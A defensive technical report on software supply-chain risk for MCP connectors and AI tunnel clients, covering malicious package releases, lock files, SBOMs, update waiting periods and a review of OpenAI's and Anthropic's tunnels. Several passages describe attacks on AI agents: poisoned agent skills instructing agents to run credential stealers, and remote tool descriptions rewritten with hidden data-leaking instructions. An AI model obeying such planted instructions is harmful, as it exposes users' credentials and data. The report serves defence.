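Corelight's rebuild rate and the length of such incidents give a rough estimate of the risk. If a machine rebuilds a connector's environment every 48 hours and a malicious release is available for 3 hours, the probability that a rebuild falls within those 3 hours is 3 ÷ 48, or 6.25%. If the rebuilds come at random intervals that average 48 hours, the probability is 6.1%.

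The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The package is somewhere in the connector's dependencies, and the declared ranges accept the bad version.
- Each rebuild takes the newest version that the ranges accept.
- The time of the rebuild has nothing to do with the time of the attack.
- Nothing else, such as a company's own package server, blocks the download.

Three hours is a reasonable length. LiteLLM's bad releases were available for about two and a half hours. Three days later, the same group attacked telnyx, a telephone-services package, and its bad releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

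A company's risk grows quickly with the number of such machines. If 20 of them rebuild independently, the chance that at least one fetches the release is about 72%. With 100 machines, the chance is over 99%, and about six would be infected. A single infected machine may be enough to expose many other systems, because an administrator's machine holds credentials for them.

The third assumption is the weakest, since people use their computers at particular times of day. LiteLLM's bad releases appeared late in the morning in Berlin and before dawn in California. If a Berlin office's laptops rebuild once every two days, and only during an eight-hour working day, the 3 hours cover 3 of 16 working hours, and the risk is about 19%. Laptops in California that were switched off overnight had almost no risk. The risk is higher for connectors that fetch their packages on every launch. At 162 launches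 a week, a server starts about once an hour on average, so anyone at work during the 3 hours would almost certainly fetch a bad release.

### Ways to hold the packages still

| Method | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the connector | The connector's own package | Every package underneath, at each rebuild |
| Lock file with digests | Every package, if the installer uses the file | Nothing until someone regenerates the file |
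| Prebuilt container, chosen by label | Nothing permanently | The whole image, when the publisher moves the label |
| Prebuilt container, chosen by digest | Everything inside the image | Anything the program downloads after it starts |
| Dependencies copied into the company's own repository | The code of every package | Only what someone commits |

Specifying an exact version is a sufficient defence when attackers tamper with the connector but not its dependencies. In November 2025 Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm by stealing publishing credentials, produced malicious versions of the genuine MCP server from Postman, a company that makes tools for testing web services. These versions had the right name and publisher, so they would have passed an identity check. Users who let npx take the newest version could have received them, but users whose configuration named an earlier version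 did not. However, the worm could just as easily have infected one of the server's dependencies, and then naming an exact version of the server would not have protected users.

A lock file closes that gap if it contains digests. PyPI warns that pip freeze, which many Python developers use for this purpose, records only names and versions and so does not produce a lock file.

Snyk points out that the malicious LiteLLM releases would have passed a digest check, because PyPI published the digests of the files the attackers uploaded. This applies to anyone who first installed LiteLLM or regenerated their lock file that morning. A lock file from the day before would have named version 1.82.6, so the installer would have ignored the new releases. Digest checks protect users who recorded the digest earlier, when the file was good.

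The launcher also has to use the lock file, which had no effect in Corelight's lab. The practical fix is Corelight's procedure of installing the software once from the lock file, then having the AI application start the installed copy instead of calling uvx or npx.

When software runs in a container, whoever builds the image must pin the dependencies. LiteLLM's official container was not affected by the March attack because the project built it from a list of pinned versions. Companies that built their own images that morning with an unpinned LiteLLM were exposed. A container also gives no protection if its start command calls uvx or npx, because it fetches packages at launch.

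Seven months later the official container was infected as well. On 21 October 2026 attackers published LiteLLM 1.107.0 through the project's own release process, which built and signed it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key for an internal tool, which staff had accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key itself. In October the attackers used it to reach a GitHub credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Releases normally also needed approval from an account locked to a device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up bug fixes.

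The release stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and the container images were available for nearly an hour longer. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images during that time. A company that had chosen "main-stable" out of caution received the malware if it pulled the image that day, while one that had pinned the previous image by digest did not.

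The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October release (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach. On the assumptions above, the two incidents together posed a risk of just under 9% to a machine that rebuilt a LiteLLM-based connector every 48 hours.

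A company gets the most control by copying the dependencies into its own repository, which programmers call vendoring. Bishop Fox, a security-testing company, recommends this for MCP servers along with lock files and digests, and the Go language has a built-in command for it. Engineers can then read each update as a change to files before they accept it. The copy also remains available if a package disappears from its registry, which was the usual reason that old Android apps could no longer be rebuilt. However, a connector with 69 packages brings in far more code than most teams will read. As a compromise, a company can keep approved copies of packages on its own server and block direct downloads from the internet, which covers every connector at once.

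### Frozen code grows old

Frozen packages also stop receiving security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server from its lock file, 40 of its packages, some of them security-sensitive, were older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, because the maintainers had not regenerated the lock file recently. A customer who follows a project's lock file depends on the maintainers to keep it current.

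Known flaws tend to be in the packages a connector depends on. Bindfort's *The MCP package looked clean. The installed tree did not* describes a scan of 31 MCP server packages from npm and PyPI. Checking the packages alone produced one finding. Scanning everything they installed produced 69, spread over 11 of the servers, and 36 of the findings were rated high or critical. Bindfort sells security checks, the sample is small, and a flaw in a package matters only if the connector uses the affected part. But the difference between 1 and 69 is too large for the choice of servers to explain.

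A team that freezes a connector therefore takes on the regular work of checking and updating it. Lagermann advises customers to follow the update advice of each server's maintainers. He has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updates any vulnerable server the next morning. A company can realistically do this for a handful of connectors, but with dozens it needs to use software for the checking or reduce the number of connectors.

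Freezing also doesn't remove the risk entirely, because each update briefly exposes the connector to new releases. A team that updates its lock file to the newest versions once a month, at a random time, has a 3 in 720 chance (about 0.4%) of installing a given 3-hour release, compared with about 6% for the machine that rebuilds every two days. Updating less often lowers this risk but leaves known flaws unfixed for longer.

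### What an SBOM can tell a reviewer

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside an artifact, with at least their names and versions. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* (2025), guidance from a software security non-profit, advises companies that use MCP servers to record each component's version, digest, licence and provenance.

An SBOM is most useful on the day of an attack. On 24 March, companies needed to know which of their systems contained LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, and many developers didn't know that they used LiteLLM. A company with an SBOM for every connector can find the affected systems with one search, instead of having somebody inspect each machine while the stolen credentials are still valid.

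An SBOM is less informative before installation. It lists components but does not show whether they are safe, so an accurate list could have included the malicious LiteLLM on the morning of the attack without any warning. Scanners compare such lists with databases of known problems, which include a malicious release only after somebody has found it. The list also covers the artifact's contents and normally omits the tools that built it. Trivy was never a component of LiteLLM, so an ordinary SBOM for LiteLLM would not have listed the program that led to its compromise.

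The larger problem for connectors is that an SBOM describes one artifact at one moment. If a customer starts the connector with uvx, it may install versions that aren't in the SBOM the vendor wrote on release day. A single release of Corelight's server would have needed 15 different SBOMs in five weeks. A reviewer should ask whether the vendor made the SBOM from the finished artifact or only from the declared dependencies, then compare it with the packages installed on the customer's machine. If they differ, the reviewer can't use the vendor's SBOM to search that machine for a compromised package.

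## Deciding when to accept updates

A team that has frozen a connector still has to decide when to move to a newer version. Postmark, an email delivery service, had written an MCP server that lets AI assistants send mail through a customer's account, and kept the code on GitHub. On 15 September 2025, a developer unconnected to the company uploaded a copy of that code to npm as postmark-mcp. The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News dates to 17 September, added one line that secretly copied the developer on every email an assistant sent.

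The security company Koi found the change because its scanning software flagged new behaviour in version 1.0.16. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), Koi reported the discovery on 25 September, eight days after the release. The developer gave Koi no explanation and deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept forwarding mail.

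Koi put the downloads at 1,500 a week and assumed that a fifth of those were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Koi says these are guesses. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, an unknown share of them by automated systems. Koi also says users had trusted the tool for months, but the malicious version came only two days after the first, so anyone who checked the package's age would have had a reason to hesitate.

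Postmark said it had no involvement and had never published its server on npm before the incident. A reviewer who started from Postmark's own site would have avoided the package. But starting from the vendor's site doesn't protect users when a genuine connector is compromised, as happened when the Shai-Hulud worm infected the unrelated Postman server.

Comparing two versions would have worked in either case. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compares version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18, a later malicious release, and reports one notable difference, the line that adds the hidden recipient. An email tool has no reason to copy every message to a fixed address on an unrelated domain, so a reader would have seen the problem within minutes. The comparison has to use the packages npm delivered, because Postmark's GitHub repository never contained the line. The tool's description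 and the fields the model fills in did not change, so a request to approve an email would have looked the same as before.

### Skills that changed after listing

In August 2026 Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a similar trick with skills for AI agents. In early July an attacker cloned the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a look-alike name. By 5 July the clone's skills, still identical to the originals, had appeared on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. On 11 July the attacker changed the skills' instructions so that agents would run software that stole credentials.

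The registry's counters showed 2,264 installs for one of the skills on 5 July, 46,600 across six skills on 11 July, and more than 1.7 million across the family by the start of August. The last figure includes repeated installs, and many of the skills refer to one another, so the number of victims is unknown. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* says the attackers waited for a solid download count. But at least 97% of the recorded installs came after the day of the change. The clean period mattered mainly because it got the skills listed and trending.

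Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report and 22 days after the change. Users still had to delete installed copies themselves. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI in July, and outside analysts found one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Several organisations check new PyPI uploads around the clock, whereas the skills trended for three weeks before Zenity happened to scan them while preparing a conference talk.

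### Three update policies

Automatic updating is often the default, as with an npx command that names no version. It delivers both security fixes and malicious updates quickly.

A stricter team fixes the version and changes it only after someone has compared the new release with the old one. This would have stopped postmark-mcp, and it suits a small connector. It is much harder to do for the many packages a connector depends on, as Corelight's test server showed.

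A waiting period is a compromise between the two. The package manager ignores any release that has been public for less than a set time, in the hope that somebody will find any attack first. The customer doesn't have to read the release, but waiting only helps if someone else finds the attack in that time, either by examining the release or by falling victim to it. Koi's scanner found postmark-mcp without a victim's complaint, whereas LiteLLM's malware was discovered because it crashed a user's laptop.

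### How long to wait

Santos-Grueiro measured how long the 41 malicious releases in his 12 reconstructed attacks stayed online. The median was 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the releases, and a seven-day wait 40. A three-day wait would also have kept out those 40, since none of them stayed online longer than 2.5 days. The remaining release has no known removal time.

The table sets those figures beside the waits that common tools apply by default. It assumes that the tool enforces the wait strictly.

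| Wait | Tools that apply it by default | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 | Would it have kept out postmark-mcp 1.0.16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | VS Code, for automatic extension updates | Fewer than half | No |
| 1 day | pnpm 11 and later; recent versions of Yarn | 36 | No |
| 3 days | Dependabot; Renovate's recommended settings for npm | 40 | No |
| 7 days | None of these tools | 40 | No, it would have ended a day before Koi's report |
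| 21 days | Snyk's automatic upgrade requests | 40 | Yes |

Other evidence also supports waiting before accepting updates. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in 2025, examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, analysed detection times in GitHub's advisory database and recommended waiting eight days.

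These studies overrepresent attacks that people noticed quickly. Santos-Grueiro's cases are takeovers of established packages, which many companies scan. Connectors are usually more obscure. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) surveyed the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry and found that the median server had one GitHub star. Postmark-mcp went undetected for eight days, the cloned skills for 22, and the xz backdoor for about five weeks. Three days is therefore a reasonable minimum for popular dependencies, but a little-known connector needs a longer wait and someone to review the changes.

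Combining a one-day wait with a provenance check would have stopped all 41 releases. Five would have gotten past the wait alone, but they all lacked provenance evidence that earlier releases of the same packages had carried, so pnpm's optional trust policy would have refused them.

### Support in package managers

Waiting periods spread quickly after September 2025, when the npm alternatives pnpm and Yarn added them. Bun followed in October and npm in February 2026. The Python installers uv, pip and Poetry now support them, as does Bundler for Ruby. *Package managers need to cool down* lists Go among the languages where support is still under discussion, although Go's tools don't pick the newest version of a dependency anyway.

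Package managers that install connectors differ in how long they hold back new releases by default. As of May 2026, npm, whose npx command starts many connectors, applied no wait unless the user set one, according to Mansharof's support article *ARTIFACTORY*. pnpm has held back releases for one day since version 11, but Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, lists strict mode as off by default, so pnpm installs a newer release if no older version satisfies the request. For example, a user who asks for an exact version published an hour ago would get it. Santos-Grueiro notes that since version 11.1.3, pnpm has enforced the wait strictly when the user sets it explicitly, even to the default of one day.

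Dependabot and Renovate propose dependency updates to a project's developers. Since August 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing a new release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects with an active Dependabot configuration had set a wait themselves by the end of April 2026. Of the projects that kept the feature and set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. Security was the reason in 83 of the 92 cases with a known motive. Many of those projects acted only after an automated checker had warned them, which makes the default more important than the documentation.

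An administrator should test that the wait works. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had misspelled the setting, so Dependabot delayed nothing. *Package manager trends* (2026) mentions an attack in which an old version of pnpm ignored the setting. It reports that version 12 of both npm and pnpm now stops with an error on an unknown setting. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* warns that its own wait doesn't cover everything a package manager installs, and recommends setting one in the package manager too. For a connector, the wait matters most in the program that starts it, because a wait in the developers' update service doesn't affect uvx or npx on an employee's laptop.

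### What waiting costs

A waiting period delays security fixes as well as attacks. A team that updates once a month and also waits seven days installs a release about 22 days after publication on average, because the seven-day wait is followed by an average of half a month until the next update.

A week's delay in accepting an update seems negligible at first. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) estimates that published vulnerabilities in npm packages took a median of about 71 months to become public after the first vulnerable version appeared. It also found at least one known vulnerability somewhere in the dependencies of 21.6% of about 1.08 million packages. A customer may have run the flawed code for years, so seven more days would lengthen the exposure by well under 1%.

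But the danger varies over those years, because attackers learn where a flaw is when it is published, and some act at once. In December 2025, attackers tried to exploit a flaw in React, a JavaScript library behind many websites, within hours of its disclosure. Waiting even one day to accept the fix would have left a system unpatched during the first wave of attacks.

How urgently a connector needs security fixes depends on who can send it input. Attackers who scan the internet for vulnerable servers can't directly reach a tunnel client that only makes outbound connections. They may still be able to reach a flaw through the data a connector handles, for example if it opens documents that strangers attach to support tickets. A remote MCP server with a public address needs fixes fastest because attackers can reach it directly.

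### Separating urgent fixes from routine releases

An update is an urgent fix if it corrects a published vulnerability in a version the customer runs. The reviewer can check this without reading the release notes, which a malicious publisher could write to sound urgent.

1. Compare the exact installed versions with a vulnerability database, such as OSV's or GitHub's, every day. Several package managers have a command for this, including pnpm and uv.
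2. For each match, find out whether the connector uses the affected part and whether outsiders can get input to it.
3. Check whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes a list of such vulnerabilities.
4. If the fix can't wait, take the earliest version that contains it, compare it with the installed one, and exempt only that version from the waiting period.

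When an update is needed to fix a problem, the earliest fixed version is usually a better choice than the newest, because it tends to bring fewer unrelated changes and has been public for longer. Other updates can wait.

Dependabot's security updates skip its waiting period, and Renovate and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, can waive theirs when an advisory covers the version in use. Kochan describes a pnpm command that repairs known vulnerabilities and adds the minimum fixed version to the list of exemptions. These exceptions depend on an advisory, so if a maintainer fixes a flaw without publishing one, the release waits with the others.

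Stricter rules can also delay a genuine fix, as happened with semver. In April 2026 the maintainers of uuid, a widely used JavaScript package, fixed a vulnerability in three older release lines. They published one of the fixes, 13.0.1, by hand, so pnpm's trust policy would have refused it. Five days later they published the fix again through their usual workflow, and the policy accepted that version. A reviewer who saw the advisory and the matching fixes in the other release lines could have approved 13.0.1 on the first day.

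### Changes on a remote server

None of these policies covers a remote MCP server, because the customer installs nothing and the operator can replace the program at any time. The operator can also rewrite the tool descriptions that the model reads, and no file on the customer's machine would change. A new description could, for example, contain a hidden instruction to include confidential data in a request.

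Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server turns harmful after earning users' trust. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, says that current MCP applications do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. As of April 2026, PolicyLayer, which sells controls for AI agents, had found no confirmed rug pull with named victims against a production MCP deployment. However, postmark-mcp turned harmful in much the same way through a package update, which shows that attackers are willing to wait before causing harm, in that case for two days.

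Ordinary changes are common, which makes harmful ones hard to spot. Kraishan studied the 8,900 servers in the official registry that had published more than one version, comparing each version with the next. In 40.6% of them, the description or destination had changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same, mostly because the description had been rewritten. In 370 cases, the server's address had moved to a different host. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Servers whose description or destination had changed under the same identifiers had about three times the odds of a serious warning from Kraishan's code scanner, which probably reflects careless development more than malice.

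Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured a slower rate, with 3.3% of descriptions changing within 30 days. But Bharti followed every server for a fixed month, while Kraishan looked only at servers that had released again, over as much as eleven months. Both studies examined only the registry's short summary of each server. The registry doesn't record the tool descriptions that servers send to the model, which appear to change more. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of their servers' initial tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%.

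### Recording and comparing tool descriptions

The usual proposal is for the AI application to record a digest of each tool's name, description and input format when the customer approves the server. The application recomputes the digest at each connection. If it has changed, the application blocks the tool and shows the old and new text side by side until somebody approves the change. Kraishan recommends that applications also record the server's host and ask the user before connecting to the server at a new host.

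Tools change so often that a customer with many servers would get frequent requests to approve harmless edits, and people who see enough of these requests approve them without reading. Bharti tested whether an auditor could save effort by rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking 5% of the registry this way caught only about a fifth of the previously listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes and periodically scanning the whole catalogue for new entries. A company with a dozen servers can do this for all of them.

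A recorded digest doesn't help if the description was already harmful when it was approved, so somebody has to read the description first. The digest also doesn't reveal a change in what the tool does. For example, every recorded description of postmark-mcp would still have matched after version 1.0.16.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that second gap by recording how a tool behaves. At approval, the system sends the tool a set of test requests and stores the answers. Later it repeats a secret random selection of those requests and compares the new answers with the old, after removing details such as timestamps that change every time. If a changed tool answers one request in ten differently, the chance that 32 random test requests all miss the change is 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3%.

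In the researchers' tests with 32 requests, altered tools passed an exact comparison in 0.6% of checks when at least one stored request could trigger the difference. Two altered tools differed only in situations that no stored request covered, so they passed every time. When the researchers put the check in front of an AI agent, the number of tasks that received corrupted data fell from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16.

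In repeated tests over eleven weeks, seven of 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers gave different answers although their version numbers had not changed. Three of the seven did so after the same versions were reinstalled.

The method can't detect a tool that answers normally while sending a copy of the data elsewhere, as postmark-mcp did. It also assumes that the server was honest when the system recorded its answers, and the method's mathematical guarantees don't cover tools whose answers depend on earlier requests. Test requests are awkward for tools that send messages or change records, since each test would actually send a message or change a record.

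A customer using a remote server has to trust its operator. If the operator publishes the server's code, the customer can instead run a fixed version on its own machines and apply the earlier checks to it. Otherwise, the most effective limit is on what the server can access. If its login can read only one project's tickets, it can leak only those tickets, however its code or descriptions change.

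## A worked review of the OpenAI and Anthropic tunnel clients

A customer can run the same five checks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tunnels using only the guides, release notes and code that the companies publish. OpenAI supplies one program, the tunnel client. Anthropic's "tunnel stack" consists of cloudflared and the proxy.

The findings apply to early December 2026 unless they give an earlier date or release. The findings on OpenAI's client come mainly from the documents for versions 0.0.10 (published on 2 July 2026) to 0.0.14 (which supports the MCP specification dated 28 July). OpenAI may have released newer versions. "Not found in public documents" means the vendor's public material doesn't appear to mention the item. The vendor may still have it, or may give it to customers who ask.

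| Check | OpenAI's tunnel client | Anthropic's tunnel stack |
|---|---|---|
| Whose code is it, and can a customer read it? | OpenAI's. Full source on GitHub under Apache 2.0 (0.0.10, July 2026). | cloudflared: Cloudflare's, with public source. Proxy: Anthropic's, with source not found in public documents. |
| Does the program match the source? | Build commands are public (0.0.10). A claim or test of reproducibility: not found in public documents. | cloudflared: outsiders can build it, but the guides don't name the version. Proxy: outsiders can't test this without the source. |
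| Who built it? | Container images carry provenance since 0.0.11, and 0.0.14 includes checksums and provenance. The installation guide has no step for checking them. | The guides give a digest for each image. Signature and provenance for the proxy: not found in public documents. |
| What does it depend on? | 0.0.14 includes component lists in a standard format. | The digests fix everything inside both images. Component list for the proxy: not found in public documents. The sample server installs a package without a version. |
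| How does it update? | The guide recommends the address of the latest release. An automatic updater: not found in public documents. | The customer changes the digest by hand, and cloudflared's own updates are off. A public list of proxy releases: not found in public documents. |

### Whose code it is

OpenAI's guide links to the repository openai/tunnel-client, so a customer who starts from OpenAI's site finds the right code. Searching by name is less reliable. Homebrew's *tunnel (deprecated)*, an entry in a popular software catalogue for Macs and Linux, installs an unrelated program from labstack/tunnel-client. That program also connects local servers to the internet, and its version number, 0.5.15, makes it look newer than OpenAI's. Nothing suggests that it is malicious. OpenAI had not yet published its own client through Homebrew when it released version 0.0.11.

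A reviewer can start with OpenAI's architecture document, which describes the layout of the code. One package makes the connection to OpenAI, another forwards requests and login headers to the private server, and a third reads the settings. The reviewer should find that the client contacts OpenAI's tunnel service, the customer's MCP server, any private web services the customer has registered, and the login server if the MCP server uses one. They should also confirm OpenAI's documented defaults that only the machine itself can open the administration page and that the client doesn't log raw HTTP traffic.

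According to OpenAI's README for version 0.0.10, the client does more than forward requests. It also contains a terminal assistant based on Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), an installer for a Codex plugin, a demonstration MCP server and a local version of the tunnel service for tests. Kurylenko called the client small, which may be true of the part that forwards requests. A reviewer can read that part first, but an attacker could hide a harmful change anywhere in the program.

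The administrators' guide lists the client's requests to OpenAI under the path /v1/tunnel/, but the README gives /v1/tunnels/ and explains that older releases used the singular form. A company that follows the guide when setting up a firewall that filters by path could block a current client.

For Anthropic's stack, a customer has to establish the origin of two images. Anthropic's *Deploy MCP tunnels with Docker Compose*, a guide to running the stack on one machine, gives both addresses. The proxy image is on a Google registry, under the name anthropic-public-registry. Google's customers choose such names themselves, so the name alone doesn't prove that Anthropic owns it, but the address's appearance on Anthropic's own site is evidence that it does.

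Cloudflare publishes the source code of cloudflared, which handles only ciphertext. Anthropic's set-up guides name no source repository or licence for the proxy, which decrypts every request and reply, so customers apparently cannot read its code. They can still unpack the proxy's image, list its files and watch its network traffic, but working out what a compiled program does takes far longer than reading source code.

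The proxy's image also contains the set-up program, which in the recommended installation creates the private key of the certificate authority that signs the proxy's certificate. Customers who don't want a program they can't read to create this key can follow the guide's manual route, which creates the keys with OpenSSL, a widely used open source tool.

Either way, the guide's configuration gives the proxy's container read access to the whole folder that holds the keys, although the proxy needs only its own certificate and key. Anthropic's *Set up an MCP tunnel*, written for Claude Enterprise customers, suggests moving the authority's key and the tunnel token to secure storage. Customers on other plans should do the same.

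### Whether the program was built from that source

OpenAI publishes the commands for building its client, but its guide, README and release notes don't say whether the result should match the download. Nor do public documents report that anyone has tried. Several features of the project would help:

- The client is written in Go, whose compiler itself builds reproducibly.
- The version number comes from a file in the release's source archive, so the build doesn't have to insert it separately.
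- The repository includes finished files for the administration page, so a reviewer can use those instead of generating new ones.
- Ordinary public builds leave out an optional component written in Rust, which would have required a second compiler.

The main uncertainty is how OpenAI builds its releases. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Onboarding Guide* gave two methods, Go's own build command and Bazel, a build system common in large companies. The Bazel instructions refer to the client by the path api/tunnel-client, which suggests that OpenAI develops it inside a larger repository and copies it to GitHub. If OpenAI builds its releases from that larger repository with different settings, a customer who uses the Go command will get a file that doesn't match the release, even without tampering. The provenance might then name a repository that outsiders can't open.

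A reviewer can try to reproduce OpenAI's Linux program from its source. Compiled Go programs usually record the compiler version, the build settings and the exact version of each dependency, and the go command can print this record. The reviewer can use the record and the commit in the provenance to build the program, then compare its digest with that of the program inside OpenAI's archive, rather than that of the archive itself. They should build from the release's source archive, because building inside a Git checkout normally adds commit details to the program. If the digests match, the reviewer has connected the download to readable source. If not, they should ask OpenAI for its build settings before suspecting an attack.

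Customers can also install a copy they compiled themselves. If they write their own MCP server in Go, they can instead include the client in it as a library, following instructions in the README. Go's checksum database then covers the library's source too.

Most of these options are missing for Anthropic's stack. A customer could build cloudflared from source, but both Anthropic guides identify it only by a digest, so the customer would first have to work out which Cloudflare release the digest matches. Without the proxy's source, no outsider can test whether Anthropic's build system added anything to it.

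### Who built it

OpenAI publishes extensive evidence with its releases. Version 0.0.11 included the first official container images, each with a commit identifier, an SBOM and provenance, as well as archives for Linux, macOS and Windows on two types of processor. OpenAI's release notes for 0.0.14 list 67 files. Besides the programs, these include checksums, provenance, licence information, public download addresses, component lists in SPDX format, and evidence about known vulnerabilities. If 0.0.14 covers the same six combinations of system and processor, most of the 67 files are records about the programs.

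Few customers are likely to use these records, because OpenAI's instructions skip them. The "Verification" section of the notes for 0.0.14 only lists the files. The "Verify" step in the *Onboarding Guide* tests whether the client is running, not whether it is genuine. The current guide for administrators, which uses the November 2026 model GPT-6.2 Astra in an example, goes straight from the download to configuration.

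The administrators' guide also contains a prompt for Codex to do the entire set-up. In it, OpenAI devotes a paragraph to keeping secrets out of chats and logs, and asks Codex to report evidence for each checkpoint. For installation, OpenAI specifies only the "supported tunnel-client". A customer can add a sentence telling Codex to compare the download's digest with the release's provenance and to stop if they differ.

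OpenAI does give such instructions for another product, the OpenAI CLI, a command-line program for its API. On the installation page, OpenAI tells users who download the program directly to compute the file's SHA-256 digest and find the matching build attestation. It names the workflow file to look for, publish-release.yml, and the branch, main, and tells users to install the program only if the filename and digest match. Checking the branch would have caught the malicious Red Hat packages in June.

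The tunnel client's documentation doesn't name an expected workflow or branch. A customer has to take these from the provenance of the first release they examine, confirm that they look reasonable, and require the same ones from then on. If that first release came from an attacker, the customer would check later releases against the wrong values.

One outside project, Codexify, already checks OpenAI's client automatically. It lets ChatGPT work on files on a user's own machine through OpenAI's tunnel. According to Codexify's *How It Works* (29 August 2026), it downloads one fixed version of the client and checks it against a SHA-256 digest stored in Codexify's code before starting it. Users depend on Codexify's author having recorded the digest of a good file, but Codexify would reject a download that was changed later.

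Anthropic's guides include the digests in the configuration that customers copy, so Docker automatically checks the images against them. The digests are on Anthropic's documentation site and the images are in a Google registry, so an attacker who broke into the registry alone could not substitute another image. An attacker who could edit the documentation could direct new customers to a malicious image. Without a signature or provenance, those customers would have no second record to check it against.

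The two guides also give different digests for the proxy, although they give the same one for cloudflared. They probably use different releases of the proxy, since one guide is for Anthropic's developer platform and the other is for Claude Enterprise. Neither guide gives a version number or date beside the digest, so a customer would have to ask Anthropic which release is newer and whether either lacks a security fix.

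### What it depends on

OpenAI's client is a single compiled program, so its dependencies can't change after the download. The SPDX files list them, and OpenAI also includes statements in OpenVEX, a format in which a vendor records whether a known vulnerability in a component affects its product. These statements can save a customer much of the work of sorting a scanner's warnings, but they are OpenAI's own judgement.

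The component list may not cover the tools used to build the administration page. OpenAI writes that page in TypeScript and Svelte, which need JavaScript build tools from npm, where most of the recent package attacks took place. A customer who regenerates the page while building from source will probably have to run those tools. Using the prebuilt files in the repository avoids this, but someone should still check that they match the page's source.

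The digests in Anthropic's guide for Docker Compose, a tool for running several containers together, fix every package inside the two images. But no list of the proxy's components was found in public documents, so if a package were compromised, the customer would have to scan the image or wait for Anthropic to learn whether the proxy contains it. Anthropic also offers a chart for Helm, a tool that installs software on server clusters. The Claude Enterprise guide specifies the chart by version number, 2.0.2, rather than by digest, so someone who controlled the registry might be able to put a different chart under that number. Anthropic advises customers to generate the chart's full configuration and review it before installing, which would show which images the chart uses and whether it names them by digest.

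The sample server in the Compose guide is much less strictly controlled. It is a minimal MCP server that greets the user by name, for customers who have nothing else to test with. Its container starts from the Python image labeled 3.13-slim, a label that moves to new builds. It then installs the MCP project's Python library, mcp, without specifying a version, so each newly created container gets the newest mcp and the newest packages that mcp accepts. The install command suppresses most of the installer's output, so the log normally won't show which versions were installed.

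The sample server also lacks the restrictions Anthropic sets for cloudflared and the proxy, which run without administrator rights and with a read-only file system. A compromised release of mcp would therefore run as the container's administrator, with access to whatever the container can reach on the company's network. It wouldn't get the tunnel's keys, because this container has no access to the folder that holds them. The example is meant for testing, but people often build real servers by editing an example. Anyone who does that here should first install from a lock file, name the Python image by digest and copy the restrictions from the other containers.

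OpenAI's client can lead to the same problem. A customer can give it a command that starts an MCP server on the same machine. The guide's example command runs a Python file, but if a customer's command uses uvx, the server's dependencies may change at each rebuild, even if the customer has checked the client carefully. The private MCP server needs its own review with either product.

### How it updates

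OpenAI's guide tells administrators to keep their runbooks, the written procedures their staff follow, pointed at the latest release. The advice has some merit because recent releases have improved security. In 0.0.11, OpenAI limited client certificates to the server they were meant for and began removing sensitive parts of web addresses from logs. In 0.0.14, it stopped the client from passing login headers to a different server when the MCP server redirects a request, and removed more secrets from the files that customers send to support.

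But the advice affects only new installations, because OpenAI's documents describe no automatic updater for the client. Machines that a company sets up in different weeks may therefore run different versions. OpenAI released versions 0.0.3 to 0.0.12 within about six months, or roughly one every three weeks, not counting test builds labelled "-dev".

OpenAI's notes for 0.0.14 don't fit this advice well. They list it as the supported version for customers who run several copies of the client behind one tunnel with login and private web services, on the assumption that all copies are identical. A runbook that fetches the latest release could leave a company with a mixture of versions. Version 0.0.14 logs a digest of each copy's list of permitted web services, so an administrator can confirm that the lists matched at startup, but the digest doesn't identify the program itself.

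According to the README for 0.0.10, the download button on the settings page instead takes its file from an address set in the tunnel service. OpenAI's staff change that address by hand when a new release becomes the supported one. The button may therefore offer an older version than the latest-release page, and administrators in the same company may install different versions on the same day. The delay could protect customers from a bad release that OpenAI withdraws quickly, but outsiders can't see when the address changes because it is in OpenAI's service.

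OpenAI labels each container image with its version and adds "stable aliases", labels that presumably move to each new release. Customers can instead name the image by its digest, which avoids the problem that hit LiteLLM's users in October.

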